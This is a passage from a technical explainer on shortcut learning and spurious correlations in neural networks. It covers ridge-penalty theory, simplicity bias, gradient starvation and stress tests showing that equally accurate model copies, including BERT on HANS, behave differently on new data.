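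In the MultiNLI task, a model judges how two sentences are related, and negation words are the spurious feature. Whitening moved the classifier towards directions with less variance on this task but made no significant difference to its worst-group accuracy. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense. The eigenvalue account explains why a penalised model prefers some features, but a developer can't assume that those features are the spurious ones.

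### Where the held-out error is lowest

The two-variable example has no noise, so its best penalty is zero. To see why a developer would choose a positive penalty, suppose each input contains 400 such pairs of variables. The label equals the core variable of the first pair plus noise with variance 0.25, and there are 2,000 training examples. Bombari and Mondelli's approximations give the values below, with the unavoidable noise subtracted from the errors. The last column extends the same approximation to inputs in which the two variables in each pair are uncorrelated.

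| Effective penalty | Held-out error | C | Error without the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.877 |
| 0.10 | 0.094 | 0.20 | 0.331 |
| 0.14 | 0.093 | 0.23 | 0.323 |
| 0.44 | 0.117 | 0.28 | 0.399 |

The held-out error is lowest at an effective penalty of about 0.14. At that penalty C is 0.23, and it continues to rise to a peak of 0.28 at a penalty of 0.44. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out data would therefore move from a model with an average C of zero to one that relies systematically on the spurious variable.

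Bombari and Mondelli prove that this happens in general by comparing how the two quantities change with the penalty:

- Near zero, the error that the penalty adds grows with the square of τ, while the error that it removes is proportional to τ. The held-out error must therefore fall at first.
- C keeps rising at least until τ reaches √m, where m is the smallest variance that the spurious part retains in any direction once the core part is known. In the example, m is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and √m is 0.44.
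- With enough examples, the held-out error is already rising once τ reaches the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which never exceeds √m. The lowest held-out error therefore lies in the range where C is positive and rising.

The proof requires the core variables to be uncorrelated with one another and to have variance 1. It also requires many examples, about 230,000 for Bombari and Mondelli's main simulated dataset, which has 800 inputs. The pattern still appeared when they used 1,000 and 2,000 examples, as it does in the table above, so the sample-size condition is far from necessary.

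Bombari and Mondelli's proof does not cover negative penalties, which reward large weights. The best penalty can be negative when the inputs outnumber the examples and the signal is strong relative to the noise, according to *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024).

Without a penalty, C averages zero, but the error after the correlation vanishes (last column of the table) is 0.877, much higher than at any of the other penalties. Noise gives each of the 800 weights a random error of about 0.03. The errors on the two variables of a pair largely cancel on the training distribution, but not after the correlation breaks. They are as often negative as positive, so they average out in C. In this example, the penalty replaces a large random error with a smaller systematic one, and the model is better both before and after the shift. A rise in C as the penalty changes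 therefore does not by itself show that a model will do worse in use.

A developer who knew which variables were core could do better than any model in the table by using ordinary regression on those 400 variables alone. The error would be about 0.063 both before and after the shift, and C would be exactly zero. Bombari and Mondelli remark that spurious correlations can help to minimise held-out error. In their setting, this is true only when the model has to be trained on both kinds of variable without information about which is which.

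In a structural failure, by contrast, the conflict remains even with unlimited data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) proves for a linear model that adding a spurious feature can lower the error before a distribution shift and raise it afterwards.

### Why large models behave as if penalised

Setting λ to zero does not prevent systematic reliance in models with many more parameters than examples, despite the zero-penalty result. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network with 300 hidden units on two image tasks, and C remained clearly positive with almost no penalty.

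They explain this with the random-feature model, in which training adjusts only the output layer. Each hidden unit applies a function σ, which is the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear remainder. When the hidden units far outnumber the training examples and the input has many dimensions, the model's predictions depend on how similar the hidden units' activity is for each pair of inputs.

The straight-line parts produce the same similarities as ordinary linear regression. The curved remainders of two different inputs are almost unrelated, so they average out over many units. But an input's remainder matches itself, which adds a constant to each training example's similarity with itself. Ridge regression adds the same kind of constant, so the two methods make nearly the same predictions on new inputs. Each training example's remainder can fit part of its label, so the straight-line parts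 don't have to fit the labels exactly. On a new input, these remainders contribute almost nothing to the prediction.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that the model matches ridge regression with this penalty:

equivalent penalty = r · (number of inputs / number of examples) + a term proportional to λ

Here r is the squared size of the curved part divided by that of the straight part. The first term remains when λ is zero, so a random-feature model relies on the spurious feature even when it is trained without a penalty and fits the training data exactly. The term shrinks with more training examples, but adding hidden units does not remove it.

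Simulations with 20,000 hidden units and 2,000 examples agreed with the formula. With tanh, a common S-shaped function for which r is about 0.1, C was positive at λ = 0. With a nearly straight function for which r is about 0.01, C was close to zero.

### Checks on images

The theorems about C and held-out error assume that the inputs are normally distributed, or nearly so, and that the label is a linear function of the core variables plus noise. Photographs satisfy neither assumption, so Bombari and Mondelli also ran experiments on two image datasets.

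The first, Color-MNIST, contains handwritten zeros and ones. They coloured most zeros blue and most ones red, so that colour matched the digit in about 93% of training images. When they fitted ridge regression, the results resembled those for simulated data: C was near zero for small penalties, rose over a range where the held-out error was falling, and declined under very strong penalties. When they strengthened the link between colour and digit, C rose and the held-out error fell. A two-layer network behaved much the same whether it was trained on all ten digits or only two.

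This check goes beyond the theory, which gives the core and spurious parts separate inputs. In Color-MNIST, the colour and the digit occupy the same pixels. Bombari and Mondelli note that when the two parts are added together in this way, even the true weights can have a C above zero, because a weight that responds to the core part must also respond to the spurious part.

For the second dataset, they took 10,000 pictures of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They treated the central 22 × 22 pixels as the core feature and the border as the spurious one. To make the border less simple, they added increasing amounts of random noise to it, which reduced the share of its variance in the largest direction. With the penalty fixed at λ = 1, C fell and the held-out error rose as the noise increased. The error on images that combined the centre of one picture with the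 border of another followed a similar trend to C.

These results agree with the eigenvalue account but don't isolate it. Noise makes the background less simple, but it also hides information in the border about the object, which weakens the correlation. Both changes should lower C. The division into centre and border is also rough, since a large boat extends into the border and some water appears in the centre.

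Practical networks differ from this theory most in that training also changes their hidden layer. Ridge regression and the random-feature model can both represent the core rule in Bombari and Mondelli's setting from the start, whereas a practical network may have to learn to represent it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network in which training adjusts both layers. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, which no weighted sum of them can express, while a third input nearly always matches the label. The network learns the third input first, which slows its learning of the correct rule. When exceptions to the spurious correlation are rare enough, accuracy on those exceptions approaches zero, even with enough training examples to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent.

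## How to predict which feature a network will learn

A network that learns its features during training learns some much sooner than others. In the star-and-moon task of Geirhos and colleagues, shape, size and location all predicted the label perfectly, but the network used location, probably because of how that network processes an image.

The network was fully connected, so each unit in its first layer had a separate weight for every pixel. Such a unit can easily detect location by adding up the brightness in the top-right and bottom-left quarters, where the stars were, and subtracting the brightness in the other two. The result is positive for every star and negative for every moon. Counting white pixels also takes only one weighted sum, but the totals for stars and moons are closer together. Recognising an outline wherever it appears takes several layers of such sums.

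A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every position, so it detects the same patterns wherever they occur. Geirhos and colleagues remark that this design would rule out the location shortcut. Such a network should fit the same images and still classify correctly when the shapes move, although they did not train one. This is true only if the network pools its detections over the whole image before the final decision, because a last layer with separate weights for each position could still use location. Even a network that pools could classify by size, so a change of architecture can remove one shortcut without making the network learn shape.

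### Networks that ignore more reliable features

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature. Testing for it requires a measure of simplicity that does not depend on what networks learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call a feature simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate two classes using that feature alone. If the feature is a single number, these pieces are thresholds. A linear feature needs one threshold, with positive examples above it and negative examples below. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four.

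Shah and colleagues trained networks on a dataset with 50 features, one simple (linear) and 49 complex (five-slab), each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training, they shuffled the values of some features among the examples, which broke those features' link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the five-slab features at once changed neither the networks' predictions nor their confidence. A network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the simplest feature when there were 249 complex ones. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing.

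The same thing happened with images. Each image had a handwritten zero or one at the top and a photograph of a car or a truck at the bottom, and each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify the photographs alone.

In these datasets the features predicted the labels equally well, or nearly so. Shah and colleagues then weakened the linear feature so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while each of the others, now with seven bands, still predicted all of them. The networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on held-out data, and shuffling the linear feature again reduced their accuracy to chance. They had fitted 98% to nearly 100% of the training examples, so they must have memorised many of those whose labels the linear feature could not predict.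 Shah and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings but found no combination that avoided this.

Using the better features would have raised the held-out score, so this failure is not structural, nor is it a chance match or a tie. A developer who sees a score of 95% may mistake the other 5% of labels for noise. Training a second model on the complex features alone would show that those labels are predictable.

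The start of training helps to explain the result. While a network's outputs are still close to zero, every example has about the same influence, and a weight in the first layer changes roughly in proportion to the correlation between its input and the label. This correlation is strong for a linear feature and zero for a three-slab feature, where one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides. Shah and colleagues proved that for data with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many random ones, a network with one hidden layer soon reaches a very low test error, with weights on the linear feature roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature, where d is the number of inputs.

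Slabs are artificial. To link their results to practice, Shah and colleagues hypothesise that the spurious features in real datasets tend to be simple.

### Predictivity and availability

A network can rely more on an easy feature than on a harder one that predicts the label better. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained a five-layer network on inputs of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature, which one weighted sum can extract. The other half carried a hard feature based on XOR, which is true when two inputs differ. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples. As the easy feature became more reliable, the network relied on it more and on the hard one less. It already relied more on the easy feature when that feature matched only 80% of labels. The network had just 256 training examples, which may have made the hard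 feature particularly difficult to learn, so 80% is not a general threshold.

Hermann and Lampinen also found a way to predict which feature a network will prefer. They trained two standard image networks on images of shapes with different colours and textures, where two of the three properties predicted the label equally well. Both networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. The same ranking was present before training. When they fitted a linear classifier to the activity that images produced in the upper layers of a network with random weights, colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture.

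Training sometimes made a feature the network didn't use harder to recover than it had been in the randomly initialised network, even though that feature predicted the label perfectly. A developer therefore can't assume that a useful feature can still be recovered from a trained model that doesn't use it.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties that earlier experiments had often mixed. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They varied availability mainly by amplification, multiplying a feature's contribution to the input by a constant. They could also make a feature harder to recover by passing it through layers of random nonlinear functions.

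The most accurate rule can rely partly on a less predictive feature. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the core feature alone predicts 90% of labels. Suppose the shortcut predicts 85% and the two features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The best possible rule then gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut and predicts 90.7% of labels. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus the best rule's reliance on it.

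Hermann and colleagues found that when the core feature and the shortcut each predicted 90% of labels, networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, networks favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut predicted 85% of labels and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, deeper networks were more biased towards it. Networks with nonlinear units had a larger bias than linear ones, which were close to the best rule.

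This last result differs from the one for ridge regression, where a larger scale made a linear model rely more on the spurious variable because of the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, and with classes that overlap as they do in Hermann and colleagues' data, training has a single best linear rule to reach, whatever the scale of each feature.

Hermann and colleagues tested availability in images by drawing a circle and a square on each image and using the colour of each object as a feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the larger object's colour, in some cases even when it was less predictive than the smaller object's. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than the objects in front of them, so networks may use them partly because of their size.

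### Gradient starvation

An easy feature does more than get learned first. It can also stop a network from learning the others, an effect that Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named gradient starvation. It follows from cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers. Let m be an example's margin, which is the model's output multiplied by the label. The margin is positive if the prediction is correct and large if it is also confident. For two classes, cross-entropy and its slope are:

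error = log(1 + e^(−m))

influence on the weights = 1 / (1 + e^m)

An example's influence is 0.5 when the margin is 0, about 0.12 when it is 2 and about 0.007 when it is 5. Once the model classifies an example confidently, that example barely changes the weights, whichever feature the model used to classify it.

The two-feature model from the first section shows the effect when the spurious feature has a larger scale. Let the core feature equal the label, the spurious feature equal three times the label, and both weights start at zero. At every step the spurious weight grows three times as fast as the core weight and multiplies a feature three times as large, so the spurious feature always contributes nine times as much to the output. When the margin reaches 5, the spurious feature supplies 4.5 of it and the core feature 0.5.

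If the core feature had been the only one, the same amount of training would have given it a contribution of 2.6. It contributes only 0.5 here because the spurious feature fitted the examples first. If the two features later disagree, the output is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, and the model assigns a probability of 98% to the wrong label. More training on the same examples does not help, because the margin grows ever more slowly and the nine-to-one ratio stays the same.

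A feature can also be at a disadvantage because it is rare. Tachet des Combes and colleagues considered a class in which every example has one feature and a fraction λ also has another. Neither feature occurs outside the class, so either is enough to identify it. Suppose that training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Under their assumptions, an input that has only the rarer feature then receives a probability of at most:

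1 / (1 + (δ / (1 − δ))^λ)

If a tenth of the examples have the rarer feature and training continues to 99.99% confidence, the limit is 72%.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every photograph of a dog and darkened every photograph of a cat. A network trained on these pictures correctly classified 100% of test pictures altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones. The researchers attribute the network's dependence on brightness to frequency, since brightness separates every altered picture, while whiskers and other details appear in fewer of them. But brightness is also a linear feature and affects every pixel, so the experiment does not show which of these advantages mattered most.

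*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if increasing the first feature's strength reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. For a simplified network with two interacting features, the paper proves that the stronger feature starves the weaker one. Hermann and colleagues point out that strength in this sense combines predictivity and availability.

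A small experiment in *Gradient Starvation* shows how abruptly the effect can appear. A network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, learned a curved boundary that followed both. The researchers then moved the groups slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now relied almost entirely on horizontal position, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Neither longer training, weight penalties nor a different optimiser restored the curved boundary.

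The paper's evidence from real photographs is less direct, because having few examples of a group can cause poor accuracy without any starvation. A network trained to distinguish blond from dark hair in pictures of celebrities was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% of the time on blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training pictures. Using a different penalty in the error measure raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% with the same pictures, so the training data contained enough information to do much better.

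The paper also reports a failure on coloured digits that can be explained without starvation. Label noise limits prediction from the digit's shape to 75% accuracy, while colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of the training images, so any method that minimises held-out error should use the colour.

### Training on the XOR rule

In the two-feature calculation, no example contradicts the spurious feature. Real datasets usually contain some exceptions, which continue to influence training strongly because the model gets them wrong. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, mentioned in the previous section, shows why a few exceptions may still not be enough for a network to learn the correct rule.

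Each input in their model consists of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two:

y = −x₁ · x₂

This rule is always correct. The third number, x₃, is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, called the minority group. The other d − 3 numbers are random. The network has one hidden layer, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, sets it to zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. Training adjusts all the weights and uses fresh examples at every step.

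The XOR rule is more reliable than x₃, but neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the label on its own. The feature x₃ has a correlation of 1 − 2λ with the label. Training goes through three phases.

In the first and shortest phase of training, each unit's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as its output weight. About half of the units start with opposite signs, but their weights on x₃ start very small, so training quickly pushes those weights through zero.

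Once the signs match, each of the two weights makes the other grow faster, so the weight on x₃ grows exponentially. The weights that encode the XOR rule can grow at a similar percentage rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. This push comes only from inputs on which x₁ and x₂ decide whether a unit is active, and such inputs are rare while the unit's weights are spread over many coordinates. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction equals x₃ on almost every input.

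The last phase takes up most of the training. Examples in the majority now have a margin of about γ, and those in the minority have a margin of about −γ. The majority examples push the weight on x₃ up and the minority examples push it down, so its growth is proportional to

(1 − λ) / (1 + e^γ) − λ / (1 + e^(−γ))

Growth slows as γ rises because the majority group, which contains nearly all the examples, comes to contribute very little. Both groups push the network towards the XOR rule, which is correct for every example.

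LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem applies to a network trained for about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. As d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority. With a suitable choice of starting weights, the number of examples is also nearly the same as for XOR alone.

The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority share must shrink as the number of inputs grows. This condition comes from the last phase. γ rises to about log(log d) during the period the theorem covers. At that point the majority's push is about e^(−γ) = 1/log d, and it must still exceed the minority's push of about λ. The limit of 1/log d falls slowly, from 0.22 for 100 inputs to 0.07 for a million. But "much smaller" has no fixed numerical meaning, so a developer can't use the theorem to decide whether 1% of exceptions is too few.

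When λ is constant, the two pushes on x₃'s weight eventually balance at γ = log((1 − λ)/λ). The combined push towards the XOR rule is then 2λ(1 − λ), down from 0.5 at the start of training. This push is weak but not zero, so the network may still learn the rule later. LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the delay for an idealised network with a single unit. The table applies their formula to an XOR weight that starts at 0.001. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

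| Share of exceptions | γ at the balance | Growth rate of the XOR weight | Time until it equals the spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | 571 |

Making exceptions 100 times rarer multiplies the delay before the network learns the rule by about 31. During that delay, held-out accuracy stays near 1 − λ, where λ is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. With 1% exceptions, a developer would see accuracy level off near 99% and might well stop training before the network had learned the rule.

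Simulations with full networks and 100 inputs support the idea that the rule can emerge later. When exceptions were common enough, several units began to encode the XOR rule after about 500 steps, and the networks eventually classified both groups perfectly. Other units still encoded the spurious feature, x₃. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary, and they have no proof for a constant λ in a network with many units.

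### What counts as simple

In all of these studies, networks tend to learn the easier feature. The studies measure a feature's ease by the number of thresholds it needs, by its amplification, or by how well a linear classifier can recover it from a random network. Bombari and Mondelli offer another measure, based on eigenvalues. A feature can be easy by one measure and hard by another. For example, a faint linear pattern needs only one threshold but has little amplification.

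Simplicity also depends on how the data represent a feature. In the star-and-moon pictures, location is linear because a weighted sum of pixels can express it. If the input were instead the shape's horizontal and vertical coordinates, measured from the centre, a star's two coordinates would have the same sign. The location rule would then be an XOR, which no weighted sum of the coordinates can express.

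A ranking of the features that networks favour on one dataset may not apply to another. The networks in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment favoured shape over texture, whereas networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, tend to favour texture. Calling texture "simple" is therefore not enough to predict what a network will learn from a particular set of images.

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) measure simplicity bias without having to name the features. They call a network biased if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space, even though the remaining directions could also predict the label. To test this, they combine the part of one input that lies along those few directions with the rest of another input, then check whether the network's output still matches its output for the first input.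 They found this bias in networks trained on real photographs, including the waterbird and landbird pictures.

Morwani and colleagues also proved a more general version of Shah and colleagues' result. If exactly one feature can separate the classes with a single threshold, and the features are independent within each class, a very wide network with one hidden layer learns to use that feature alone, however many complex ones there are. The proof assumes that the starting weights have a particular scale and that training converges. A practical drawback of their measure is that a single direction in pixel space need not correspond to anything a person would call simple.

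Training details also affect which feature a network learns. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits and found that colour dominated early in training and the digit later. Adding random noise to the images increased the reliance on colour, while using smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) reduced it. However, none of the batch sizes that Shah and colleagues tried made networks use the complex features in their data. Li and colleagues give a theoretical reason why small batches should favour the core feature, but they assume that the network already contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut.

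In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the bias was stronger in deeper networks. Depth and weight decay also affect which rule a network learns in the bracket task described in "How a model's internals can show which rule it learned". A prediction that holds for one network may therefore fail for another trained on the same data.

### Why simplicity bias often helps

Large networks seldom end up with one of the many exact fits that fail on new examples, and simplicity bias is one of the usual explanations. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation contributes to this. Features that many examples share quickly reduce the error, which leaves only a small gradient for learning the peculiarities of individual examples. This helps considerably when the data contain thousands of chance correlations.

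*Gradient Starvation* makes a similar argument. If the dominant feature is equally reliable in training and in later use, failing to learn the weaker features can prevent overfitting. The paper illustrates the opposite case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. If a network learned to follow the arrows, training would no longer push it to learn chess, although the book contains the information it needs. Following the arrows would fail only in games without them.

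Simplicity does not always improve held-out accuracy. Shah and colleagues' noisy linear feature lowered their networks' accuracy by about five points. Simple features are not always spurious, either. The background of a bird photograph is a core feature when the label is the habitat.

### What a developer can predict before training

A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can make a useful prediction before training. The developer needs some examples with labels for both the core and the spurious feature, and can then measure three things:

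- How often each feature matches the label in the training data.
- How well a linear classifier can recover each feature from the activity of the untrained network, averaged over several random seeds.
- How many training examples contradict the spurious feature.

The network will probably rely on a spurious feature that is at least as predictive as the core feature, much easier to recover, and almost never contradicted. The experiments suggest that changing the random seed will not help much then.

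The prediction is much less certain when the core feature is more predictive and the spurious one is more available. None of these studies gives a formula for how much extra availability makes up for a given loss of predictivity. The 80% and 90% figures in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment apply to one small network and one artificial task. A developer can repeat their approach by training small models on versions of the data in which the spurious feature is more or less reliable, but the result may change with network size.

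These measurements also cannot predict when a network will move beyond a shortcut. The XOR analysis suggests that the delay depends strongly on how rare the exceptions are, but its numbers apply to an idealised model.

Pretraining also makes prediction harder. Many developers now start from a model already trained on a large general dataset, so a network with random weights is no longer the right comparison. The natural substitute is to measure how well a linear classifier can recover each feature from the pretrained model, but these experiments did not test whether that predicts which features further training will favour. Morwani and colleagues note that pretrained models contain a rich set of features and that further training on a small dataset may not use all of them.

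Checking the untrained network also requires data in which the core and spurious features disagree. If they match on every example, a classifier that recovers one recovers the other equally well, and the comparison cannot show which is easier to recover. A developer who has collected or constructed examples in which they disagree should set some aside, because they can also show which feature the trained model uses. Measurements of this kind cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought to look for.

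## How to test whether equally accurate models behave differently on new data

The most direct way to look for shortcuts in a trained model is to train the same model several more times and compare the copies on inputs where the candidate features disagree. D'Amour and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure and applied it to image, text and medical models. It has four steps:

1. Train the model several times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed.
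2. Confirm that the copies have nearly the same held-out score, so that all of them belong to the near-optimal set.
3. Run every copy on one or more stress tests, which use inputs that the held-out test does not cover.
4. Measure how far the stress-test scores spread, whether held-out scores predict them, and whether the spread is larger than chance would produce.

A wide spread in scores between equally accurate copies of a model on a stress test shows that the pipeline is underspecified. The average score matters as well, because the copies can score similarly and still fail if they all rely on the same shortcut.

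### How to design a stress test

A stress test needs what D'Amour and colleagues call a contract, a statement about the model's behaviour precise enough that a test could show it to be false. For example, "changing the ground under a cow should not change the label" is a contract, but "the model should be robust" is too vague to test. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test.

A subgroup test splits the test examples by some property and scores each group separately. For the cow and camel classifier, a developer would compare accuracy on cows on grass with accuracy on cows on sand. This requires a label for the ground in each photograph but no new photographs. The test fails if the collection has no cows on sand, because the developer then can't tell whether the model is recognising the animal or the ground.

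A shifted test scores the model on altered data or data from a different source. The developer can add noise to existing test images, for example, or collect new ones with another camera or at another hospital. A lower score shows that the change matters, but a new hospital differs from the old one in many ways, so the score alone seldom identifies the feature responsible.

A matched-pair test changes one property of an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. It can detect a dependence that doesn't show up in average scores. Suppose that swapping the backgrounds of 1,000 animal photographs turns 100 right answers into wrong ones and 100 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy stays the same, even though the swap changed the answers for 200 photographs. The results can mislead if the edit also changes something else, since a pasted background may leave a visible edge around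 the animal. Swapping one grassy background for another is a useful control for such effects.

### How to compare the copies

The spread of stress-test scores across models means little without a baseline. When the stress test and the held-out test use the same scale, the natural baseline is the spread of held-out scores. Otherwise, D'Amour and colleagues compare the stress-test spread with known differences between models of different designs.

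The next step is to calculate the rank correlation between the copies' held-out and stress-test scores. If it is high, the copies were not equally good, and the developer can keep the one with the best held-out score. If it is near zero, the held-out score does not help the developer choose among them.

The last check is whether the differences in score could be due to chance, since even equally good models get different scores on any finite test. D'Amour and colleagues estimate how much of the spread is due to chance by calculating the spread they would expect if the errors fell at random among the models.

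### Results for image models

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet 30 separate times.

One set of stress tests used the held-out photographs with severe corruptions, such as pixelation. Another used ObjectNet, a crowdsourced collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

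| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard deviation of ResNet-50's accuracy is about 22 times as large on pixelated photographs as on the originals. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 such copies will typically be about 11 points apart. Chance cannot explain this difference, because the corrupted set has the same 50,000 photographs as the held-out set, and random errors on that many would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy on the corrupted images, since the 95% confidence interval for every correlation included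 zero.

The ObjectNet results are less striking. The spread on ObjectNet was twice as large as on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 113 kinds of object for ResNet-50, and five times as large for BiT. It was still larger than random errors would produce (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT), whereas the spread on the held-out photographs was not (p = 0.20 and 0.47). For BiT, the rank correlation between ObjectNet and held-out accuracy was 0.47 (interval 0.13 to 0.71), so the held-out score would help a developer somewhat in choosing among these copies.

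### Results for medical models

Another model detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it 10 times and tested the copies on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased eye higher than a random healthy one. The AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test (p = 0.007), even after they accounted for the new camera's smaller set of images (287 versus 3,712).

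D'Amour and colleagues also compared the calibration of two of the copies. A model is well calibrated if disease is present in about 30% of the eyes to which it gives a 30% risk, and likewise for other values. The two copies had nearly the same calibration on each of the four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that refers every patient above a fixed risk would therefore refer different patients depending on which copy it used.

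The evidence from a skin-condition model is weak. D'Amour and colleagues again made 10 copies and compared their accuracy on different skin types. Accuracy varied more between copies on some skin types than it did overall, but it would vary more on types with few images by chance alone. The researchers allowed for this by shuffling the skin-type labels and recalculating the spread many times.

| Skin type | Images | p-value |
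|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV shows more variation than chance would normally produce. With four independent comparisons, at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would occur by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory. The results justify a larger test but do not establish that the seed affects fairness between skin types.

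The researchers trained 15 copies of the kidney-injury model, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. They changed the recorded time of day in the test data and removed the blood tests that are not directly relevant to kidney injury. The copies did worse on these records, and their scores varied more. In two copies that differed only in their seed, the changes reversed different numbers of decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. A hospital that changed its blood-test schedule therefore could not rely on an audit of one copy to predict which patients another copy would miss.

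### Results for text models

BERT is a language model from 2018 that developers fine-tune for particular tasks. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times on the same text with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times for each task, which gave 100 models per task.

One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. In the stress test, the researchers checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. They then correlated each model's preferences with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. A model that ignores gender would have a correlation near zero. The correlations for the 100 models ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the models had similar accuracy on the task.

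A second task was to decide which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among models of different types, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. Accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the strength of the correlation with employment statistics. The models therefore didn't need a strong gender shortcut to do the task well, and a developer could look for a copy with a weaker one without giving up accuracy.

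McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found an even wider spread with a simpler experiment. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on MultiNLI (MNLI), a task in which the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, changing only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on the standard test ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. Pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of the test examples, and about two thirds of the examples were answered correctly by all 100 copies.

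The stress test, HANS, tests whether a model relies on shared words as a shortcut. In the MNLI training data, a sentence that reuses the words of another often follows from it. HANS includes pairs where it doesn't, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across the 100 copies.

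Random guessing would score 50% on HANS, so a copy that scores 0% is applying the word-overlap rule every time. Even the best copy, at 66.2%, often misses a distinction that English speakers make easily. Retraining 100 times and keeping the best copy would therefore reduce reliance on the shortcut but would not produce a model that reliably distinguishes subjects from objects.

The copies were reasonably consistent on five of HANS's six main categories. On the sixth, where all the words overlap but the implication fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. An average over the whole of HANS would have hidden much of this variation. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many equally good solutions and that nothing in BERT's design strongly favours the ones that rely on grammar.

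D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS test with their five pretrained models and found a rank correlation of 0.07 between MNLI and HANS accuracy. They also ran a dozen other stress tests involving spelling errors, negation, numbers and similar changes. Unless two tests targeted the same weakness, a model's result on one was usually a poor predictor of its result on the other. A developer therefore needs a separate test for each requirement.

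### How much of the spread is noise

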